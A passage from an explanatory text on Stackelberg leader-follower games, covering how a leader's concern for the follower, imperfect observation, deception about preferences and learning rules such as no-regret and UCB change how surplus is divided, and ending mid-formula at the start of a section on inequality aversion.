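The alignment weight λ is 0 for a selfish leader and 1 for a leader who values the follower's gains as much as his own. The follower cares only about her own gains, whatever the value of λ.

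Francis Edgeworth described such a coefficient in 1881 and called it "effective sympathy". Economists now use it for firms with overlapping owners, since a company whose shareholders also own its competitor has a reason to care about the competitor's profit. *Free entry* (2024) charts the average weight among the 1,500 largest American firms, calculated from the holdings of institutional investors. Researchers on self-driving cars often express the weight as an angle, the "social value orientation". The tangent of the angle is λ, so 45 degrees means λ = 1 and 27 degrees means λ is about one half. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) classes drivers near 45 degrees as prosocial.

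Like the surplus, λ requires a common unit for the two payoffs.

### A little concern may change nothing

In the quality game, the provider gives good service with probability *p*. As long as *p* is at least 1/2, the customer buys, and he gets 3 − *p* while she gets 2*p*. A provider with weight λ therefore maximizes

3 − *p* + 2λ*p* = 3 − (1 − 2λ)*p*.

If λ is below 1/2, the provider wants *p* to be as low as possible, so he sets it at 1/2 and the customer gets 1, the same as from a selfish provider. If λ is above 1/2, he always gives good service and she gets 2. He loses 1 for every 2 that she gains from better service, so he provides it only if he values each unit of her gain at more than half a unit of his own.

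The follower's payoff moves in steps like this in every finite game, because a caring leader still has a best commitment at a corner of a best-reply region. Changing λ only changes which corner he prefers.

The follower's payoff never falls as the leader gives it more weight. Suppose the leader's favorite commitment gives the players *L* and *F* when his weight is λ, and *L'* and *F'* when he has a larger weight λ'. Then *L* + λ*F* ≥ *L'* + λ*F'* and *L'* + λ'*F'* ≥ *L* + λ'*F*. Adding these inequalities and canceling gives (λ' − λ)(*F'* − *F*) ≥ 0, so *F'* is at least as large as *F*. The proof requires that the leader knows the follower's payoffs and that she replies to the commitment she sees, whatever his motives for making it.

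Traffic models produce similar steps as the leader's power changes, rather than its concern for the follower. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, 2026) studies a stretch of highway where some cars are joining and others are leaving. A controller steers the autonomous cars to reduce delay for everyone, and human drivers then pick their lanes selfishly. As the share of autonomous cars grows, total delay stays flat over some ranges and falls only at certain thresholds. This is because human drivers can cancel out the effect of a small fleet. For example, if a few autonomous cars leave a crowded lane, human drivers who would have left it can stay.

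### A caring leader and a caring partner

When firms choose quantities, their choices can change smoothly with λ. In the market where the price is 12 minus total sales, a leader who sells *q* earns *q*(12 − *q*)/2 and leaves the follower (12 − *q*)²/4. Maximizing the first plus λ times the second gives

*q* = 12(1 − λ)/(2 − λ),

and the follower earns 36/(2 − λ)². A selfish leader sells 6 and leaves her 9. At λ = 1/2 he sells 4 and both earn 16, exactly as two selfish firms would if they chose simultaneously. So a weight of one half only makes up for the harm that leading does. At λ = 1 he sells nothing, and she has the market to herself and earns 36. No weight makes both firms better off than 16, because the follower loses below one half and the leader loses above it.

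If the same caring firm chose at the same time as its rival instead of leading, it would sell 12(1 − λ)/(3 − λ), and the rival would earn 144/(3 − λ)². At λ = 1/2 the rival would earn 23.04, which is 7.04 more than it earns by following. In this market, the rival earns less by following than by choosing simultaneously at every weight below 1. A leader needs a weight of (1 + λ)/2, halfway between λ and 1, for the follower to earn as much as it would if it chose simultaneously with a firm of weight λ.

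The simultaneous figures assume that the rival knows the partner's weight. If she thought a partner with λ = 1/2 was selfish, she would sell 4 and he would sell 3, and she would earn 20 instead of 23.04. A follower doesn't need to know the weight, because she sees the leader's quantity before choosing her own.

In the price market, where a firm sells 12 − 2*p* + *p'*, the same steps show that the firm that cares about the other charges 12(5 + λ)/(14 − λ) as leader and 12(5 + λ)/(15 − λ) when both firms set prices simultaneously. The other firm earns 6498/(14 − λ)² as a follower and 7200/(15 − λ)² in the simultaneous game.

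| λ | Quantities: follower earns | Quantities: simultaneous rival earns | Prices: follower earns | Prices: simultaneous rival earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 16 | 33.15 | 32 |
| 1/4 | 11.76 | 19.04 | 34.37 | 33.09 |
| 1/2 | 16 | 23.04 | 35.65 | 34.24 |
| 3/4 | 23.04 | 28.44 | 37.01 | 35.46 |
| 1 | 36 | 36 | 38.45 | 36.73 |

Concern for the other firm helps that firm in every column, but it never reverses the effect of leadership. A leader differs from a firm that moves simultaneously only in considering how his choice will change the follower's reply. A small change in her reply affects his profit but hardly affects hers, since she has already picked the reply that maximizes it. Like a selfish leader, he therefore moves toward larger quantities or higher prices, and the earlier rules about the slope of the follower's best reply still apply.

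In the price market, the leader earns at least his Nash profit of 32 as long as the weight λ he puts on the follower's profit is no more than about 0.24. As λ rises from 0 to that level, the follower's share of the surplus rises from 89 to 100 percent. At higher weights the leader earns less than his Nash profit, and at λ = 1 he earns 29.40. Their combined profit is then 67.85, still less than the 72 they would earn if both charged 6, because the follower keeps undercutting him.

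### A leader who also cares about customers

Economists who study firms that care about others' payoffs have mostly studied state-owned companies. In a mixed duopoly, a public firm competes with a private one. The public firm maximizes total surplus, which is both firms' profits plus consumer surplus. It therefore gives its rival's profit a weight of 1, but it gives consumer surplus the same weight.

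In this example of the quantity market, the public firm has a cost of 2 per unit and the private firm has no costs. The costs differ because, as Poyago-Theotoky explains in *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises*, a public firm with the same constant costs as its rival would serve the whole market at cost. If the firms choose simultaneously, the public firm sells 8 and the private firm sells 2 at a price of 2. If the public firm leads, each sells 4 at a price of 4. If the private firm leads, it sells 10 at a price of 2 and the public firm sells nothing. The table compares the private firm's profits with those it would earn against a selfish rival with the same costs as the public firm. In the price market, both firms have zero costs, as before.

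| Market and rival | Simultaneous | Private firm follows | Private firm leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities, selfish rival | 21.78 | 16 | 24.50 |
| Quantities, public rival | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Prices, selfish rival | 32 | 33.15 | 32.14 |
| Prices, public rival | 23.51 | 20.88 | 24 |

In the quantity market, a selfish leader and a public leader both happen to sell 4, so the private firm earns 16 either way. Compared with simultaneous play against the same rival, the private firm loses 5.78 when the leader is selfish and gains 12 when the leader is public.

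The public firm benefits from its rival's output, so it cuts its own sales to let the cheaper producer sell more. In *Endogenous timing in a mixed duopoly*, Amir and De Feo (2014) identify this as the reason mixed duopolies behave differently from private ones. They give general conditions under which one firm leads in equilibrium, and in all those cases private profit and total surplus are higher than under simultaneous play.

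When the firms compete on price, the same motive hurts the private firm. The public firm wants its rival to charge less, so as leader it lowers its own price, and the rival lowers its price in response. Bárcena-Ruiz proves in *Endogenous Timing in a Mixed Duopoly* that following is the private firm's worst role in a family of such markets. The private firm would earn more by following a selfish leader, because the public leader, though it gives the private firm's profit full weight, also cares about the customers who pay that profit.

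If the firms can choose when to move, those that set prices both move early, so neither leads. Debashis Pal showed in 1998 that firms that set quantities never move simultaneously. *Does Timing of Decisions in a Mixed Duopoly Matter?* (Balogh and Tasnádi, 2011) reports that either firm can lead in Pal's model if there are two firms and two periods, but that the order in which private firms go first is always an equilibrium. In the example, that order, with the public firm following, also gives the highest total surplus, at 70, compared with 56 if the public firm leads and 54 if the firms move simultaneously.

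Many firms are only partly public and maximize a weighted average of total surplus and their own profit. In the quantity example, such a firm sells 4 as leader whatever the weights. In the simultaneous game, its sales rise from 2.67 to 8 as it puts more weight on total surplus, passing 4 when the weights are equal. So compared with the simultaneous game, the private firm loses as a follower if the leader puts less than half the weight on total surplus, and gains if it puts more. This helps explain why *Endogenous timing in a mixed oligopoly with semipublic firms* (2010) finds that simultaneous production can again be an equilibrium when the state is only a part owner.

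A caring firm that can't lead may even lower the total surplus it is trying to maximize. *Alternative Strategies of a Public Enterprise in Oligopoly* (De Fraja and Delbono, 1989) compares a public firm that leads, one that moves simultaneously with its rivals, and one that maximizes profit. Suppose there are three private rivals, the price is again 12 minus total sales, and producing *q* units costs any firm *q*²/2. In simultaneous play, total surplus is 55.84 if the public firm tries to maximize it and 56 if the firm maximizes profit. The caring firm expands until its last unit costs twice as much as its rivals' last units, which crowds out cheaper production. A public leader takes this crowding out into account and raises total surplus to 56.25. It can never do worse than the selfish firm in the simultaneous game, because it could always commit to that firm's output.

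### Caring only about harm

A leader might want to avoid harming the follower without wanting to help her. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) presents such a leader, a car that plans its path by predicting how a human driver will respond. The car incurs a penalty of λ times any increase in the human's cost above a baseline, but gets no reward for reducing that cost below the baseline.

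In the quantity market, with the selfish Nash profit of 16 as the baseline, such a leader would cut his sales from 6 to 4 as λ rises to 1/2, then cut them no further. The follower would never earn more than 16, however large λ is. But if the baseline were the 36 she would earn without him in the market, almost any sales he made would count as harm, and he would behave like an ordinary leader with weight λ. In the price market, a baseline of 32 would have no effect, since she already earns more than that from a selfish leader.

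Sun and colleagues found in simulations that as λ rose, the car left a larger gap when it merged in front of a human driver, who then had to brake less. They also tried three baselines for measuring harm: the car isn't there, the car does whatever is best for the human, or the car carries on as before. When a human wanted to turn right into the car's path, the car slowed down under the first two baselines to let the human go first. Under the third, the human would have had to wait anyway, so going first counted as no harm and the car went ahead. Adding the courtesy term brought the model's predictions significantly closer to recorded human driving, so people may weigh harm to others in a similar way.

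### Caring about the wrong thing

Sun and colleagues assumed that the car knows the human's costs. Using the alignment weight λ requires a similar assumption, that the leader knows the follower's payoff, because λ measures only how much he cares about it.

A leader who cares about the follower but misjudges her payoffs can leave her worse off than a selfish leader would. In the invented three-by-three game, the follower loses *d* whenever the leader plays High. Suppose *d* is 6, so her Nash payoff is 2. A selfish leader mixes High and Low equally, and she gets 0. A leader with λ = 1/3 who knows *d* commits to Low, which restores her payoff to 2. A leader with the same λ who believes *d* is 0 thinks High gives her 5, so he commits to always playing High, and she gets −1.

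He wouldn't discover his mistake by watching her choices, because *d* doesn't affect her best replies. Caring more about her welfare wouldn't help either, because it would only make him more determined to play High.

### Several partly aligned leaders

A follower may do well even if no leader is close to fully aligned. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) models several AI providers who each commit to a rule for conversing with a user. The user knows the rules and replies as well as she can.

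Their main condition is that some weighted sum of the providers' interests comes close to the user's. In their example, a doctor consults several medical models. Each model favors good treatment but also favors drugs from the company that sponsors it. A sale for one company is a lost sale for another, so if all the companies have models, these biases cancel in the average.

In one version of the game, the user tries out the providers and then picks the one that serves her best. Collina and colleagues prove that in equilibrium she does as well as she would with a perfectly aligned provider, up to an error that depends on how closely the weighted sum matches her interests. So competition can protect her even if no provider puts enough weight on her welfare to be a good sole leader.

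One experiment tested whether the condition is realistic. A language model judged 1,000 ethical scenarios, and its answers were treated as the human's values. Rewording the model's instructions in 100 ways produced imperfect copies. The best weighted mix of the copies matched the original substantially better than any single copy did. However, the copies' errors came from random rewording, while commercial providers may share biases. For example, if all providers gain when users spend more time chatting, no weighted average of their interests removes that bias.

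## How does the division change when one side knows too little?

Nearly every result so far assumes that the follower sees the commitment exactly and that the leader knows the follower's payoffs. When either assumption fails, the division of surplus can change a lot. A follower who sees the commitment poorly often gets more than one who sees it well. But a follower who doesn't know her own best reply can lose everything she would have gained.

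### A commitment the follower may misread

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even a slight chance of misreading the leader's choice eliminates the advantage of leading. The table uses the payoffs from Bagwell's example, which Turocy (2016) works through by computer in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*. The leader can be thought of as a firm that can expand or hold its output, and the follower as a rival that can yield or resist.

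| | Yield | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| **Expand** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Hold** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Hold gives the leader more than Expand, whatever the follower does. So in the simultaneous game he holds, she resists, and both get 4. If he leads and she sees his choice, he expands and she yields, which gives him 5 and her 2.

Now suppose she sees only a signal of his choice, and the signal is wrong 1 percent of the time. If she is sure that he expands, she will treat a signal of Hold as an error and yield anyway. But then he can hold without changing her reply and get 6 instead of 5. So he doesn't expand in any equilibrium in single actions. In the only such equilibrium, he holds, she ignores the signal and resists, and both get 4. The argument works for any error rate above zero. In this game, the errors help the follower by doubling her payoff.

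Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies. Suppose the signal is wrong with probability ε and the leader expands with probability 1 − ε. After a signal of Hold, he is equally likely to have held or expanded, so the follower is indifferent between yielding and resisting. If she yields with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε) after that signal, and always yields after a signal of Expand, he is indifferent between holding and expanding. Because he sometimes holds, the signal carries some information, and her occasional resistance stops him from holding more often.

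With an error rate of 1 percent, the game has three equilibria:

| Leader expands | Leader gets | Follower gets |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 4 | 4 |
| 1% of the time | 4.01 | 3.97 |
| 99% of the time | 4.99 | 2.01 |

The last equilibrium approaches the ordinary leadership outcome as errors become rarer. Turocy finds that such an equilibrium exists as long as the signal is right at least three quarters of the time.

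Theorists disagree about which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens's selection theory picks the equilibrium closest to the leadership outcome. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) show that in generic games at least one outcome of the game without noise survives when the noise is small. But in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, Schlag and Oechssler (2001) let populations of players learn or evolve in Bagwell's example, and play often settled on the equilibrium where the leader has no advantage.

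Leaders kept the advantage in the laboratory. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, used a game with the same structure, in which leading gained the leader 1.60 marks and cost the follower 2.40. When the signal was wrong 1 percent of the time, 13 of 20 leaders expanded in the first round and 19 did in the fifth. When it was wrong 10 percent of the time, only 7 of 20 expanded in the first round, but 14 did by the fifth. In another group that played ten rounds with the same 10 percent error rate, 9 of 11 leaders were expanding at the end. Followers mostly believed the signal, resisting in only 16 of the 212 cases where they saw Expand, and leaders learned to rely on this.

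A small cost of looking can be more damaging to the leader than a small error rate. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in standard quantity and price markets, such a cost leads to the same payoffs as if the follower couldn't see the leader's choice. If the follower in the earlier quantity market paid to look some of the time and guessed otherwise, exactly one quantity would maximize the leader's expected profit. She could work out that quantity without looking, so she has no reason to pay, and the two firms are back in the simultaneous game. Her profit rises from 9 to 16. In the price market, where both firms gain from leadership, the same reasoning lowers her profit from 33.15 to 32, so she would be better off if she couldn't avoid seeing his price.

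Bagwell's own game is less fragile in this respect. If looking costs *c*, there is an equilibrium in which the leader expands with probability 1 − *c* and the follower looks half the time. The leader still gets 5, because with only two actions he can be indifferent between them.

### Estimating a mixture from a few draws

A follower who sees only the leader's actions has to estimate the probabilities behind them, as someone watching airport patrols must do from a record of past days. Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, study a follower who doesn't know the leader's payoffs, sees a number of independent draws from his mixed strategy, and responds as if the observed frequencies were the true probabilities. They prove that in most games outside pure conflict, the leader's best mixed commitment is not robust to even a tiny amount of this uncertainty.

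In Conitzer's table, the leader's best mixture is close to fifty-fifty, with Down just likely enough for the follower to play Right. But if she sees an odd number of draws from a fifty-fifty mixture, Up is the more frequent half the time. She then plays Left, and his average payoff is 1.5, however many draws she sees. He therefore has to play Down more often to allow for her errors:

| Draws she sees | Leader plays Down with probability | Leader gets | Follower gets |
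|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.79 | 2.16 | 0.77 |
| 99 | 0.62 | 2.37 | 0.62 |
| Unlimited | just over 0.5 | almost 2.5 | just over 0.5 |

The follower does best when she sees the fewest draws from the leader's strategy. If she sees only one, mixing isn't worthwhile for the leader, and she gets her full Nash payoff of 1. Each further draw lets him reduce the margin. Muthukumar and Sahai show how to construct such margins in general, so that the leader's payoff approaches the leadership payoff as the number of draws grows. They also show that he can gain only slightly more than the leadership payoff by keeping her uncertain about his strategy.

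In games of pure conflict, the follower's errors benefit the leader. In one example, the leader's best commitment is a fair coin toss, which gives him 1/2 if the follower knows the odds. If she sees only one draw, he gets 3/4 on average, and her payoff falls by the 1/4 he gains.

### When a leader can commit only partway

A firm that builds a factory rules out some levels of output without fixing one. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2024) models this kind of commitment by giving the leader a list of sets of actions. He publicly picks one set, and then both players choose their actions at the same time, with the leader restricted to his set. He never gets less than his lowest Nash payoff if the sets divide his range into intervals, but he can get less with other kinds of sets.

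Their example is a quantity market in which the price is 4 minus total output and producing *q* units costs 3*q* − 0.4*q*². In the simultaneous game, each firm produces 0.45 units and earns 0.124. A leader that can commit to any quantity produces 1 unit, which drives its rival out of the market, and earns 0.4.

Suppose instead that he can choose only between a middle range, from 1/8 to 1/3, and everything outside it. If he picks the outside set, his rival may expect him to make just 1/8, and so make 0.73 herself. He would then like to make about 0.23, but that is in the range he gave up, and 1/8 is the best quantity he has left. Her expectation is therefore correct, and he earns 0.024. To avoid this, he picks the middle range, makes 1/3 and earns 0.081, a third less than in the simultaneous game, where he has no power to commit. She earns 0.185, half as much again as in that game.

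The leader's loss depends on the rival's pessimistic expectation about the outside set. In another equilibrium, the leader picks that set and both firms earn 0.124. Bizzotto and colleagues note that the leader never earns less than his Nash payoff if, whichever set he chooses, the players then play the equilibrium that is best for him.

The loss also requires firms to react strongly to each other. Under some regularity conditions, it is possible whenever the product of the slopes of the two best replies at the Nash equilibrium is more than 1/2. Here the product is 0.69. In the earlier quantity market it is 1/4, and applying the paper's theorem there shows that no list of sets can reduce the leader's profit below his Nash profit of 16.

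The same analysis applies when the leader can choose any action and a mediator tells the follower only which set contains that action. Vague information about a commitment can therefore leave the leader worse off than making no commitment.

### A leader who cannot tell two followers apart

The leader may also be the one who lacks information. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a warden can patrol one of two wildlife areas and a poacher attacks one. Black-market prices determine whether the poacher is type A, who values area 1 much more than area 2, or type B, who values them equally. The warden thinks the types are equally likely. Each cell lists the warden's payoff, then type A's, then type B's.

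| | Attack area 1 | Attack area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Patrol area 1** | 1; −1; −1 | −1; 1/3; 1 |
| **Patrol area 2** | −1; 3; 1 | 0.99; −1; −1 |

If the warden knows he faces type A, he patrols area 1 three quarters of the time. Type A is then indifferent and gets 0, and the warden gets 1/2 when she attacks area 1. If he knows he faces type B, he divides his time equally, and both players get 0. Each type would also get 0 in the Nash equilibrium, so neither type gains or loses when the warden leads.

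If the leader doesn't know the follower's type and has to use one mixture for both, his best choice is to divide his time equally. More patrols in area 1 would send type B to area 2. Type A now gets ½ × (−1) + ½ × 3 = 1, while type B still gets 0. Economists call type A's gain an information rent, which she receives because the leader can't treat her differently from type B.

The warden might try to learn the attacker's type by watching which area she attacks. If he patrols area 1 for 60 percent of the time, type A's best reply is to attack area 1 and type B's is to attack area 2. But type A can attack area 2 during the test. This lowers her payoff by 0.8 per round until the test ends, and afterwards the warden takes her for type B and she gets 1 per round.

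Gan and colleagues propose that the leader commit in advance to a policy for each apparent type, chosen so that no type gains by imitating another. The warden again patrols area 1 three quarters of the time against an apparent type A. Against an apparent type B, he patrols area 1 slightly more than half the time, so that a real type B attacks area 2. To imitate type B, type A would also have to attack area 2 and would get −1/3, so she does better to behave as herself and get 0. The warden averages 0.2475, compared with 0.25 if he could see her type and 0 if he used one mixture for both. He takes back the whole rent and loses almost nothing, because keeping up the imitation would leave type A worse off in this example.

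Gan and colleagues prove that even approximating the best such policy is computationally intractable in general, under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP. The problem becomes tractable if the leader can randomize over policies and makes honesty the best choice for every type.

### Acting as if one had other preferences

The warden at least knew the two possible types. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, consider a follower who can imitate any preferences at all. The leader learns her apparent preferences from her replies and then makes the commitment that is best against them. One of their examples, with a number filled in, is:

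| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 0 | 0, 0.1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 0, 0.1 |

In the simultaneous game, the follower plays Right, so the leader gets 0 and she gets 0.1. If he leads and knows her payoffs, he plays Top 90 percent of the time, which is just low enough for her to play Left. He gets 0.9 and she still gets 0.1. But if she always behaves as if Right were worth 0.99 to her, he has to play Bottom 99 percent of the time to get her to play Left. He then gets 0.01 and she gets 0.99, which raises her share of the surplus from zero to 99 percent.

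Birmpas and colleagues show that a follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least his security level. She answers the commitment she wants with the reply she wants, and every other commitment with the reply that is worst for him. She is in effect the leader, because she makes a rule commitment and he adapts to it.

A leader can't protect himself by looking for replies that no genuine preferences could explain, because the follower can reach the same outcomes with replies that fit an ordinary payoff table. Birmpas and colleagues give an efficient method for computing the best table for her to imitate.

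Gan and colleagues point out that such pretense can help the leader too. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, both players get 1 when the leader knows that the follower prefers defection. If she instead acts as if mutual cooperation were worth slightly more to her than the 5 she could get by defecting against a cooperator, the leader commits to cooperating almost every time, and both get about 3. She has to keep cooperating despite the temptation to defect, or he will learn her real preferences.

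A follower who meets the leader only once has no reason to give up anything now to mislead him, because she can't benefit from it later. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Personnat, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses this assumption in a model where new followers arrive each round and the leader learns how common each type is. In a game of fixed size, the leader's total loss from ignorance grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so his average loss per round shrinks toward zero. Followers of a rare type may still earn a rent, since the leader learns the proportions of types but not which type each follower is.

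A leader can also learn about the follower by making offers. In *Learning in Repeated Multi-Objective Stackelberg Games with Payoff Manipulation* (Srisawad, Branke and Tran-Thanh, 2025), he offers part of his own payoff for a reply he likes, and each acceptance or refusal narrows down what she wants. Early on he may offer more than he needs to, and she keeps the difference. Over unlimited rounds, one of the paper's policies converges to the offer that is best for him. In *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025), the leader instead chooses the actions that reveal most about a follower whose replies contain random errors. Both methods assume that the follower considers only the current round. A follower who looked ahead could refuse acceptable offers to make the leader think she requires a larger share.

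### When the follower learns by trial

So far the follower has known her best reply. If she has to find it by trial and error, she becomes the one who adapts, and the leader can exploit how she learns.

The usual standard for such learning is regret. It is the payoff the follower would have earned by playing the single best action in every round, given what the leader actually did, minus what she earned. A no-regret rule makes her average regret per round go to zero whatever the leader does, which guarantees her at least her security level in the long run.

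*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Yuan Deng, Jon Schneider and Balasubramanian Sivan, 2019) examines how much a leader can get from a follower like this. He can always get about his leadership payoff by repeating his best commitment, adjusted slightly so that she strictly prefers the response he wants. For example, if he plays Down with probability 0.55 in Conitzer's table, Left gives her 0.1 less per round than Right. If her regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 100, she can't play Left more than about 1,000 times. He averages 2.45 in the rounds when she plays Right.

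He can get more against some no-regret rules. Many of these rules favor whichever action would have earned the most so far, with some randomness added. The following invented game, similar to one of theirs, shows the weakness of this approach.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 1 | 0, −5 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, −5 | 0, 5 | 3, 0 |

An ordinary leader commits to Up, the follower plays Left, and they get 2 and 1. Now suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and she always plays the action with the best total so far. He plays Up for the first half and Down for the second:

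| Rounds | Leader plays | Follower plays | Leader gets per round | Follower gets per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Up | Left | 2 | 1 |
| 501–600 | Down | Left | 1 | −5 |
| 601–1,000 | Down | Right | 3 | 0 |
| **Average** | | | **2.3** | **0** |

After the switch, she stays with Left for 100 rounds because of its good record, then moves to Right. Middle would now earn her 5 a round, but it would have lost her 2,500 in the first half, so its total doesn't get back to 0 until the last round. Her regret is still zero, because she earned 0 overall and would have earned the same by playing Middle or Right in every round. Left in every round would have lost her 2,000.

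Swap regret, a stricter measure, detects the mistake. For each action she used, it measures how much more she would have earned by playing some other action in just those rounds. She would have earned 2,000 more by playing Middle in the 400 rounds when she played Right.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan prove that if the follower's average swap regret goes to zero, the leader can't get more than his leadership payoff in the long run. Each of her replies must be nearly her best against his average behavior in the rounds when she gave it, so he could do about as well by committing to one of those averages. A mediator doesn't help him for the same reason.

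Learning with no swap regret prevents the leader from gaining by changing his behavior, but it doesn't protect the follower from ordinary leadership. In Conitzer's table, such a follower still gets about 0.5, half her Nash payoff.

### A buyer who loses her rent

Learning can also eliminate the follower's information rent. Suppose a product is worth 2 to a buyer on half of all days and 3 on the other half, and the seller doesn't know which kind of day it is. A fixed price of 2 sells every day and earns him 2 a day, while a fixed price of 3 sells only half the time and earns him an average of 1.50 a day. He therefore charges 2, which leaves her an average rent of 0.50 a day.

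*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman et al., 2018) shows that a seller can take nearly all of a buyer's surplus if the buyer chooses her bids mainly by their total past payoffs. In a simpler, invented example, the seller gives the product away for 9,700 days and charges 100 for it on each of the last 300. The buyer learns the price only after taking the product. She keeps separate records for low-value and high-value days, and takes the product as long as the record for that kind of day shows a gain.

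On high-value days, she gains 3 × 4,850 = 14,550 during the free period. She then loses 97 on each purchase, so her gain reaches zero at the end of the 150 remaining high-value days. On low-value days, she gains 9,700 during the free period, then loses 98 on each purchase and stops after 99 purchases. The seller collects 24,900, or 2.49 a day, and she is left with nothing.

In this case even swap regret, calculated separately for the two kinds of day, is close to zero. But she never compared the two records. If she had stopped buying on high-value days when she stopped on low-value days, she would have kept nearly 5,000. She never considered behaving like a buyer with a lower value, the same kind of imitation that earned the type A poacher her rent.

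A learning rule protects the buyer if it compares her earnings on high-value days with what she would get by acting as she does on low-value days. She then earns at least that much on high-value days, and the seller's average revenue can't exceed the 2 he would get from a fixed price. Braverman and colleagues constructed a learning rule against which the seller can do no better than charge the best fixed price.

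### Exploiting an optimistic learner

Another common learning rule, upper confidence bound or UCB, deliberately tries actions that the learner knows little about. In each round, the follower plays the action with the highest score:

score = average payoff so far + *c*√(ln *t* / *N*).

Here *t* is the round number, *N* is how often she has tried the action, and *c* sets how much she values exploration. UCB has low regret when the average payoff of each action stays the same, but a leader can change his behavior.

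Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş (2026), in *Optimism as a Vulnerability*, describe how he could exploit this. He first rewards a target reply to give it a high average, then switches to a mixture that benefits him while she keeps playing that reply because of its past rewards. They assume that he knows both players' payoffs and can see her averages and counts. They also assume that one of his mixtures makes the target reply her best, and that another gives him more than his leadership payoff if she plays the target reply, even though that reply is no longer her best.

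Let *V* be his leadership payoff per round. The scheme gives him more than *V* on average if

trapped rounds × (his payoff in the trap − *V*) > earlier rounds × (*V* − his lowest payoff in them),

provided he returns to his leadership mixture once she escapes. If the preparation takes at most about √(*T* ln *T*) of *T* rounds and the trap lasts for a fixed fraction of *T*, his total gain grows in proportion to *T*. But these are conditions, and the proof doesn't establish that a leader can meet both. With a fixed *c*, the trap can't keep growing with *T* forever, because the score of a neglected action rises without limit as ln *t* grows.

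Their main test used this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0.45 | 0, 0.55 |

A leader who plays Top with probability 1/11 makes the follower indifferent between Left and Right. If she plays Left, he gets 0.91 per round and she gets 0.5, which would give him 181,818 over 200,000 rounds. The deceptive leader got 150,188. A leader who played the 1/11 mixture against the same learner got only 95,009, because the learner was indifferent and often played Right.

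The leader would have done better with an ordinary margin than with deception. If he played Top 15 percent of the time, UCB would try Right only a little over 100 times, and he would get about 169,900. The follower would get 0.53 per round instead of 0.5. The deception did not harm her in this test, because the generous early rewards raised her average to about 0.57 over the preparation and the trap together.

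In randomly generated games with ten actions per player, the deceptive leader did worse than one who repeated his leadership mixture. Their average total payoffs over 20,000 rounds were 2,107 and 9,897, respectively.

Kocabay and colleagues also tested followers with other learning rules in the small game. One follower reset its records after a sudden drop in reward and escaped the trap in three rounds. Against it, the deceptive leader earned slightly less than the one who repeated his leadership mixture. Another follower used EXP3, a randomized no-regret rule, and escaped after about 14 rounds. The deceptive leader still averaged 172,436 against it, though results varied widely between runs. Even this average is less than the 181,818 he would get by leading a follower who knows her best reply and breaks ties in his favor.

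## Do human followers accept the share that theory gives them?

The learning followers in the last section made mistakes, but they cared only about their own payoffs. Many people also care how their payoff compares with the leader's. If the leader takes too much, such a follower may give up some of her own money to make him lose more.

### A quantity market in the laboratory

In 2001 Steffen Huck, Wieland Müller and Hans-Theo Normann published an experiment on quantity leadership. The price was 30 minus total sales and each unit cost 6, so this was the earlier quantity market with every quantity doubled. In theory, if both firms choose simultaneously, each sells 8 and earns 64. If one leads, it sells 12 and earns 72, while the follower sells 6 and earns 36.

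Hildenbrand (2010) reports in *Cournot or Stackelberg Competition?* that the 134 students chose whole-number quantities from a printed payoff table for ten rounds. They kept the same partner throughout in some sessions and changed partners every round in others.

Müller and Tan (2011), in *Who acts more like a game theorist?*, report results for firms whose partners changed. Firms that chose simultaneously sold close to 8 each, as predicted. Leaders sold only 10.19 on average, and their followers sold 8.32, which is more than the best reply to 10.19 of about 6.9.

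In *Estimating a Parsimonious Model of Inequality Aversion in Stackelberg Duopoly Experiments*, Lau and Leung reanalysed the 220 trials with changing partners. Followers gave the best reply in 50.9 percent of them. Of the other 108 replies, 92 were too high and 16 too low. Leaders chose the predicted quantity, 12, in about 27 percent of all trials but in only 13.6 percent of those in the ninth round, so they moved further from the prediction with experience.

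One possible explanation is that, as Hildenbrand points out, a firm loses little by choosing a quantity near its best one. Hildenbrand compares this with an experiment on the Traveler's Dilemma by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt. When the penalty for the higher claim was 180, about 80 percent of participants made the equilibrium claim, but when it was 5, about 80 percent made the highest claim possible. Small losses probably account for some of the noise in the quantity market too, but small mistakes should fall both above and below the best reply, and most of these were above it.

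Overproducing is also a cheap way to punish. If the leader sells 12, the follower can choose among these replies:

| Follower sells | Follower earns | Leader earns |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36 | 72 |
| 7 | 35 | 60 |
| 8 | 32 | 48 |
| 9 | 27 | 36 |

The first extra unit costs her 1 and costs him 12.

### How much envy does it take?

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the standard model of such behavior in 1999. A player's utility is

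own payoff − α × (amount by which the other is ahead) − β × (amount by which she is ahead),

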